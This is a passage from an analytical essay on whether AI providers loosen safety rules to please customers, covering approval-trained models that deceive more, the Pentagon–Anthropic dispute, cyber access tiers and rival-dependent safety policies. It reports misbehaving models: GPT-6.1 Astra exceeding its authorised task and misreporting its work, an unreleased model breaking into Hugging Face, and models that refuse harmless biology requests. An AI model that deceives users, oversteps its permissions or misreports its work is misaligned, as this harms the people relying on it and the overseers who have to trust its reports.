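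The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, which make the effects look larger than the absolute changes do. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In sales, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The abstract also sets a 4.9% gain in votes beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's.

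Within each model, the link between success and deception is weaker. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly improved, and Llama's posts won more engagement while becoming more accurate. Even if every misleading pitch had won its contest, deception would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained in sales. The rest must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. So the experiment is better evidence that training models for approval can make them more deceptive than that customers reward lies.

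### Would real customers behave like simulated ones?

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama models and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its result with simulated customers. The simulation therefore seems to be a good substitute for people when measuring first impressions of a sales pitch. El and Zou did not run the same check for voters or social media users.

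The rise in deception depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographics instead of short biographies. The trained models again won more contests, and populism and misleading sales claims again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore firmer for sales than for the other two settings, although the increase in misleading sales claims was small.

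Real customers can also discover a lie after they buy. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description said nothing about silicone. A buyer who receives a hard plastic case can return it and leave a bad review, which the simulated customers could not do. Returns and bad reviews should discourage lies about watch cases more than lies about loans or health supplements, where customers may never learn that the seller misled them.

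### What do companies want from a model?

In all these experiments, the person judging the answer was also the one reading it. But a deployer often buys a model to talk to other people, and the deployer may be held responsible for what the model tells them. The mortgage lender from earlier might gladly pay for an assistant that refuses to discuss an applicant's religion, because a screenshot of such a discussion could end up in court.

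But this caution covers only risks to the deployer. The same lender gains if its assistant hides a cheaper loan and the borrower never finds out. El and Zou note that the harm from deceptive marketing usually falls on the public, and that companies may be held accountable only when they are found legally liable. A company may therefore want a model that avoids anything that could embarrass the company but will compromise the interests of people who can't hold it to account.

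None of these experiments involved companies choosing a model, and the other evidence is indirect. Deployers may have asked for the lighter moderation that Lipphardt and colleagues found on developer interfaces, or providers may expect deployers to add their own filters. Cost was the main reason for switching in the Dataiku survey, but that doesn't show whether companies would pay extra for a model that refuses more or is more honest.

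A cautious company may still end up with a permissive model if it chooses models by user satisfaction. Refusals will lower its satisfaction scores within days and flattery will raise them, while a lawsuit over bad advice may take years to arrive or never come. To choose a stricter model, the people responsible for legal risk would have to overrule scores that their colleagues see every week.

Companies that find it hard to replace their main vendor may put less pressure on providers than individual users do. Like New York's luxury-car owners, they are less likely to leave, so providers have less need to please them. Providers are less protected from this pressure when a deployer can send only its refused requests to a competitor.

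## What happened when the US government demanded fewer restrictions?

The US Department of Defense can put far more pressure on an AI provider than a mortgage lender can. In 2026, the department dropped Anthropic after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. This is the best-documented case of a large deployer leaving a provider over its restrictions, though the department was shopping for contract terms rather than particular model outputs.

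### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely uncontested history of the dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model, was already looser for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. The policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

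In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so other providers faced the same demand.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

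At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities but said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

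The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

Anthropic had therefore given way on most of its terms before it refused to concede more. This looks like catering to a customer that could buy from another developer, but Anthropic may also have judged that rules written for the general public did not suit the military.

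### More than a lost customer

Hegseth's order tried to do something close to forbidding other customers to use an AI developer whose restrictions the government disliked. A bank that disliked a credit rating had no such power over other banks' choice of agency.

Anthropic estimated for a lawsuit that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Some of the effect was visible within weeks. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

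A provider considering a similar limit now has to weigh the risk of losing other customers as well as the contract. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, gave this little weight because in March she had suspended the measures challenged in her court. However, a second label, imposed under a different law, stayed in force during those months. The growth suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from the Pentagon, but not necessarily from every company that does business with the Pentagon.

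Anthropic also had a new model, Mythos, that the government still wanted. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. A provider can refuse some demands and still be hard to replace if its model is unusually capable.

### What did other providers accept?

The court record contains much less about the companies that stayed. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei had just lost a customer to the company he was criticising, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

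Hegseth's remark about other vendors is not much better evidence. He made it while negotiating. Also, a vendor that had never objected to a use might still have had a rule against it. The judgment does not establish which limits OpenAI kept or what any other rival signed.

Three details of those agreements would show whether a rival had catered to the Pentagon. The first is what the company's rules banned before the negotiation. A company that dropped a ban on military surveillance to win the contract loosened its standard, but one that never had such a ban gave up nothing by accepting all lawful uses. The second is whether any limit in the agreement goes beyond the law. A promise not to allow illegal surveillance adds almost nothing to a contract that already permits only lawful uses. The third is whether a company that gave up a contractual ban kept a filter that blocks the same requests,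 because the filter could restrict the Pentagon more than the ban had.

Opinions differed inside the rival companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth applied the supply-chain label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

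On August 27, Lin struck down the label under the first law, along with the president's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

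She also found serious flaws in the procedure. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, did it instead. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why he would have wanted a deal if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

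Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She also did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, saying it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The second label rested on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in government purchasing. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk of the kind the law covers. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also found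 that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, rather than because of Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

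The two courts disagree about the government's motives, but their orders can both stand because they concern different measures. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling did not revive the government-wide ban or the wider ban on contractors, which Lin had blocked.

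Neither ruling is necessarily final. When Lin ruled, Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

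### Changing the contract and changing the model

News reports often say the dispute was over "guardrails", which could mean either contract rules or a model's own tendency to refuse. The two bans were contract terms. Using Claude for mass surveillance would have broken the contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed. The monitoring software in the government version could not block anything.

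Deleting the two bans would therefore have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do without changing any of Claude's answers. A provider can also sign a contract for all lawful uses and then deliver a model whose training makes it refuse some of them.

Such refusals did occur in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises a sworn statement saying that Anthropic had also fine-tuned a Claude model for classified work. So the company was already adjusting how its models behaved for government users while it refused to change the two contract terms.

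During the lawsuits, the government shifted its case from the contract towards the model. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued that a future version might arrive with hidden changes. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court majority took seriously a similar concern, the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations.

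Lin thought the Pentagon could manage this risk because it tests each new model and decides when to install it. Testing helps but may not catch everything, because Weidener and colleagues found that some models' refusal rates depend heavily on their standing instructions. The government's concern about unexpected refusals is reasonable.

The risk that Claude might refuse at a bad moment is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic, because a replacement could also refuse, whatever its maker had promised in the contract. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's change of supplier is good evidence that it wanted different terms. To find out whether it also got a more compliant model, someone would have to test Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks.

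### The sentence that would have banned refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, briefly proposed to regulate refusals directly. Its March 2026 draft of a standard clause for AI contracts included a rule that a system "must not refuse" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

The GSA's sentence went further than the Pentagon's demand in one respect, because complying might have required a provider to retrain a model or remove a filter, not just delete two lines from its usage policy. If a model had refused a federal laboratory's harmless biology request, the laboratory could have called the refusal a breach of contract, and the provider could have replied that the model had made a mistake rather than applied a policy. The sentence would have been hard to enforce because nobody can easily tell from a refusal which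 explanation is right.

The GSA dropped the sentence from its June draft. The final clause took effect on October 19 and mainly protects government data. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles such data, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The final clause overrides a vendor's policies and terms of service only where they conflict with it. A vendor's limit therefore still applies unless another part of the clause requires a use that the vendor forbids. An agency that wants the limit removed would have to negotiate, as the Pentagon did. The wording may change again, because the GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal purchasing rules and must still put it through formal rulemaking.

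### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

The government argues that elected officials, and those who answer to them, should decide how the country defends itself, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. It also argues that a company should not be able to use a contract clause to ban the armed forces from a use that Congress has not banned. The majority in Washington wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

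Thayer (2026) makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. One detail of the negotiations supports him. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander could not sensibly depend on such a call during an attack. Lin read the suggestion as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations.

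Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it believes the product cannot serve safely. On autonomous weapons, this is partly a technical judgement, and the company that trained the model has relevant knowledge. On surveillance, the argument is more political. If the law has not caught up with what AI can do, "all lawful uses" includes everything that legislators have not yet considered.

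These positions conflict less than the public quarrel suggests. Officials can have the final say over military operations without every company having to supply them, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But a company's right to decline a sale does not give it a say in operations after it has sold the product. If the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon could have let the contract end and switched to another supplier with Anthropic's help. The label and the wider bans are much harder to justify on the government's own argument, because they punished Anthropic for a choice it was entitled to make.

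Even an orderly change of supplier would have done little to protect the Americans whom the Pentagon might surveil. They are not parties to the contract and may never learn which model analysed their data. Anthropic's refusal protects them only if the next provider keeps a similar limit or Congress writes one into law.

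## Have providers loosened their rules for other paying customers?

No ordinary deployer can press a provider as hard as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, but providers have still relaxed several of their rules since 2025. They have reduced refusals for approved customers, loosened content rules for everyone, brought back a flattering model after users complained, and rewritten safety policies to depend partly on what rivals do. Each change counts as catering only if the provider made it to win or keep customers, and some of the changes may not have harmed relying parties.

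### Customers who get fewer refusals

A company testing its own systems and a criminal planning to attack someone else's can both ask for a program that exploits a known software flaw. Their wording may be identical, so a filter based only on the request has to block both or neither. OpenAI and Anthropic now check who is asking and relax the filter for those they approve.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation write attack tools and break into systems whose owners have agreed to it. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks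 and any request with a stated malicious intent.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a lower tier (Blue) and a higher tier (Red). The table shows OpenAI's account of how much difference each tier makes for different models.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
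| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Customers can't get these exceptions just by paying. Anthropic requires a paid plan and proof of identity, and for Red Team Access it also requires evidence such as a testing accreditation or public research. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase "alone does not guarantee access". It has also been slowest to loosen the rules on its newest models. Customers would presumably most like to have those models without restrictions, so a provider that mainly wanted to please customers would have started with them.

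Competition may still have affected how quickly the programmes grew. In April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's expanding programme, which offered verified users a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. By December, a verified individual with a paid Claude plan could use newer Mythos models with fewer blocks. These dates are consistent with Anthropic losing security customers to OpenAI, but also with it needing those months to build better filters and a way of checking applicants.

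Anthropic also widened what approved companies could do for their own clients. In October it was not yet reviewing applications for customer-facing security products, but by December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own prompts are still ineligible. Without this restriction, one approved company could pass its exemption to thousands of people whom nobody had checked.

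The relying parties here are the people whose systems an approved customer might attack. They have lost part of a filter, but in exchange customers undergo a background check, Anthropic can inspect stored records for misuse, and defenders may find the flaws before attackers do. Without figures on how often approved users abuse their access, nobody outside the companies can say whether the relying parties are better off. But Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which we would not expect if it were most lenient with the customers who have the most to spend.

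Anthropic makes similar exceptions in biology. It lets some users reach models without its usual filters after checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. If a model refuses a laboratory's requests about harmless proteins, this access is a better remedy than switching to a model that refuses nothing.

Ordinary developers get lighter moderation with no such check. Besides reporting the judges' figures, Lipphardt and colleagues ran a trained classifier on each answer separately. It counted 82% of website answers as moderated, compared with 58% of answers from the developer interfaces. The classifier agreed with human annotators only about 60% of the time, so the gap is uncertain. Neither OpenAI nor Google disclosed a difference in policy. Unless deployers add their own filters, their customers unknowingly lose some protection they would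 have had on the public website.

### Looser rules for everyone

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT. It also described progress towards a version for adults, based on the principle of "treating adults like adults". It said it had introduced software in most markets to predict which users were under 18. None of this required users to pay extra or prove a need.

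OpenAI said it was responding to user feedback. Complaints can put competitive pressure on a provider, since users who complain may leave. But a monopolist would also want to remove refusals that protect nobody, and relying parties lose nothing when those disappear. Four months after the promise, OpenAI still had plenty of over-caution to remove. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused 58% of requests about harmless proteins, as well as every openly harmful request. A fall in the refusal rate for harmful requests would be the sign of catering.

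An earlier change is harder to classify. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. It said persuasion did not meet the policy's definition of severe harm, and it kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The change left voters with a rule against misuse but without OpenAI's commitment, under that policy, to measure how persuasive its models were becoming. There is little sign that paying customers asked for the change.

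### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a "people-pleasing communication style". Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

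Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying users. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that he also promised a warmer tone and more customisation. In this case, subscribers got an exception because they were paying, without showing any need for the model, and people on the free plan did not get it back.

This is closer to catering than anything in the cybersecurity programmes. OpenAI had decided to replace a model, customers threatened its revenue, and it gave way. But the episode is limited evidence about competition, because OpenAI loses the same revenue whether a customer who cancels joins a rival or gives up on chatbots. OpenAI also restored an old product rather than rewriting a rule about honesty. It said that users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style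 and warmth". Some of those who protested may have wanted only the warmth, which a model can have without telling people that they are right when they are wrong.

The effect on later models could matter more. OpenAI said the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. To find out whether those models also became more flattering, someone would have to give GPT-5 and its successors the same disputes and count how often each sided with the user.

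OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not choose the model, the share among those who could was higher. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) reported that a host of a live podcast with Altman said the show was receiving thousands of messages about GPT-4o. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers kept the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI.

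Most people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT were both the customer and the person relying on its output. Their use could also affect others. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a flattering model were less willing to repair a relationship. The developer interface left a bigger gap in protection. OpenAI made no change there when it announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, so a deployer could keep using the model to talk to its own customers after ChatGPT users lost access.

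### Promises that depend on rivals

Providers discuss competition most openly in their safety policies, which cover catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

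The last condition would keep OpenAI from copying the most permissive provider, but would still let it loosen its rules until they were only slightly stricter than that provider's. Two companies could not both keep a promise to stay slightly stricter than the other. If every company promised only to stay slightly stricter than the worst, one reckless rival could lower the standard for all of them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

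OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause. But rivals can affect its decisions without one. Under the framework, its safety advisers are also supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models, when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions for formally reducing the requirements do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed.

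Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now recommends a list of safety measures for the whole industry but commits unconditionally to only some of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

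Some commitments now depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. If it clearly leads in developing highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its main competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it can't. The policy gives Anthropic the most discretion in the most likely situation, a close race against at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

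Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer). So by the company's own account, competition was a cause of the change. This was mostly competition to develop better models, and nobody has shown that a customer asked for a weaker policy. But a developer that falls behind will also lose customers.

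Opinions differ on how much the public lost. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions always allowed the company to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic will no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. GovAI, an AI governance research group, prefers an honest policy to promises that the company would break, but worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that others will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

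Both sides are partly right. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing biological filters, so no user faced a weaker filter because of the rewrite. But the public lost an assurance about a future model, and the people exposed to a catastrophe rely on such assurances because they have no other way to influence the company.

### Where providers became stricter

Over the same period, providers tightened other rules, which sometimes clearly hurt customers. In April 2026, Anthropic's new filters began to interrupt security researchers' work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that earlier material in a conversation could cause the filter to reject even a simple follow-up question, forcing the researcher to start again. One researcher called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". Anthropic offered exemptions for work with a legitimate use, but not for work such as writing ransomware, malicious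 software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

So the exemptions and the filters arrived as parts of one system. An approved researcher in December may get more refusals than an unapproved researcher got before the filters existed. To call the programme a loosening, we would need to compare it with the earlier rules as well as the new default.

Some filters may also serve the provider's interests. UK AISI's documentation lists "reasoning_extraction" beside hacking and biology among the categories that can cause a Claude model to decline a request. Competitors could use a model's reasoning to train their own models, so blocking attempts to extract it may protect Anthropic's business at least as much as it protects the public.

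In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release the following month, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and accurately reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

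This is good evidence that providers don't always give in to commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about honesty towards relying parties. A programming assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product for the paying customer, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold it back. The lender in the earlier example would likewise object to an assistant that deceived the lender, but would have no such reason to object to one that deceived borrowers on the lender's behalf.

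OpenAI had already paused training for about two weeks that summer and made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). These measures mainly guard against models acting on their own, which no customer wants, so they conflict with customers' wishes only where they raise prices or cause delays.

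### Do successive models refuse less?

The available scores have moved in both directions, though models might become steadily more permissive if providers were catering to customers. Claude became much stricter on biology between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra also produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

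The OpenAI results come from the company's own tests. Outside researchers could produce a better record by putting the same questions to every version, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* does for refusals on social issues. But no study appears to have isolated the effect of competition on refusals or honesty. Models have also become more capable, which gives providers a reason to add filters. Even if a new model refuses more than the last one, it might have refused still more without competition.

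Becker and Milbourn got around a similar problem because Fitch gained more market share in some industries than in others. For a comparable test of AI, researchers would look for a permissive new model that is a serious rival in only some languages or tasks, then check whether established providers loosened their rules more in those languages or tasks. They would need scores from before the rival arrived, and they could not collect those afterwards from a model that its provider had withdrawn.

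### Would an AI provider cater as rating agencies did?

Rating agencies in structured finance depended on a few very large clients, but a typical deployer is too small for its loss to matter much to a provider. Even some large partners have had to accept Anthropic's terms. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is open to only some customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires.

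Small customers can still influence a provider if enough of them want the same thing. No single driver mattered much to a garage in New York, and no single subscriber mattered to OpenAI in August 2025. But a crowd of small customers can't easily negotiate a private favour. They can push a provider towards fewer refusals or a warmer tone, which nearly all of them notice, but they are much less likely to push it towards higher house valuations, because few of them are lenders.

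A provider's rules also usually apply to everyone, whereas a rating agency could enlarge the AAA portion of one deal without changing how it treated other clients. A provider that loosens its main model for a lender also loosens it for fraudsters, and any researcher with an account can measure the change. Access programmes weaken this safeguard because they let a provider treat customers differently. Outsiders can read the published criteria but not the decisions on individual applications, so a provider could quietly favour a large customer by approving a weak application.

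A provider loses little money from a single unwelcome answer, because it normally charges the lender as much for a low valuation as for a high one. A rating agency, by contrast, typically earned its fee only if the issuer published the rating. Fallback software changes this for refusals. On OpenRouter, when one provider's model refuses a request and a rival's complies, the rival gets the money. The first provider loses only that request, but it loses it immediately, without the customer deciding to leave, and it can count these losses. This gives providers a stronger incentive to relax borderline refusals than the occasional departure of an annoyed customer does.

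The biggest difference is that Moody's sold an opinion under its own name, and investors bought bonds because of it, whereas a lender that uses a language model to value a house usually presents the figure as its own. The model's provider therefore has no endorsement to sell, and an endorsement was the main thing issuers paid Moody's for. A lender that wants high valuations may not need the provider's cooperation anyway, since it can write generous assumptions into its instructions to the model.

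But anonymity also removes a reason to be careful. A rating agency that inflates its ratings puts its future profits at risk, because investors know which agency issued them. An investor who loses money on an overvalued house will rarely learn which model produced the estimate, so the provider's expected loss is close to zero. Providers have much more to fear from a cyberattack or a biological weapon that investigators trace to their model, and they have built their strictest filters for those subjects.

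## Would disclosure rules stop it?

An investor who doesn't know which model valued a house also doesn't know how many other models the lender tried. The obvious remedy is to require the lender to disclose both. Bond issuers, companies that change auditors and doctors who prescribe painkillers have faced similar rules or proposals. The results have depended heavily on who receives the information and whether they have to look at it.

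### Why investors need to know that a rating exists

Theory suggests that disclosure rules could help. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, two agencies rate a project honestly, and the issuer decides how many ratings to buy and which to publish. If investors know that the issuer bought two ratings but see only one, they assume the other is bad, because the issuer would have published a good one. Hiding it gains the issuer nothing, so it publishes both.

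This reasoning fails when investors can't tell whether an issuer hid a second rating or never asked for one. Suppose half of all projects are good, each rating is right 80% of the time, and half of issuers quietly buy a second rating. (These figures are invented, and in the full model the number of ratings depends on their price.) An issuer that bought a single rating and got a good one has an 80% chance of having a good project. An issuer that is hiding a bad second rating has a 50% chance. Investors see one good rating in both cases, so the best they can do is treat every such project as 68% likely to be good. They are right on average, but they pay too much to the issuers that hid a rating and too little to the others.

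To fix this, a disclosure rule needs to reveal only that the second rating exists, because investors can work out the rest. Issuers would gain too. Without the rule, they cannot convince anyone that they haven't shopped, and they end up paying for ratings they would rather not buy.

For the mortgage lender, disclosing an honest count of the valuations it obtained could therefore work almost as well as publishing them all. But the count would have to include different instructions and repeated runs as well as different models. Otherwise a lender could reword its instructions 20 times and truthfully report that it had used one model. The theory also assumes that whoever sees the count knows how to interpret it. A fund that buys thousands of loans could work out a discount, but a borrower probably couldn't.

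### A rule that never took effect

In autumn 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed something close to what Sangiorgi and Spatt recommend. An issuer that used a credit rating to sell a registered bond would have had to disclose every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies and any final rating it had obtained but not used. Preliminary ratings would have included spoken hints, ranges, and even an agency's view of a type of deal before anyone had chosen the loans for it.

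A large gap in the proposal was that issuers would not have had to disclose preliminary ratings from the agency whose final rating they published. The SEC feared that requiring this would discourage useful discussion between issuer and agency. But Griffin and colleagues' evidence on CDOs suggests that agencies adjusted their own results to suit issuers. A bank that persuaded an agency to raise its preliminary rating from AA to AAA would not have had to disclose the AA.

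The SEC also asked the public whether preliminary ratings based on incomplete information would mislead investors, whether issuers would stop approaching small agencies if every conversation might end up in a prospectus, and whether agencies would find less formal ways to hint at a rating. These questions went unanswered because the SEC never adopted the rule. According to Sangiorgi and Spatt, it became a low priority because the Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC many other rules to write about rating agencies and did not explicitly require this one. The disclosure rules that the SEC adopted in 2014 apply only after an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating, so they do not reveal the ratings it rejected.

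New York's attorney general had tried another approach in 2008, when the three largest agencies agreed to charge for preliminary ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that charging up front reduces shopping but doesn't eliminate it.

### What companies say when they dismiss an auditor

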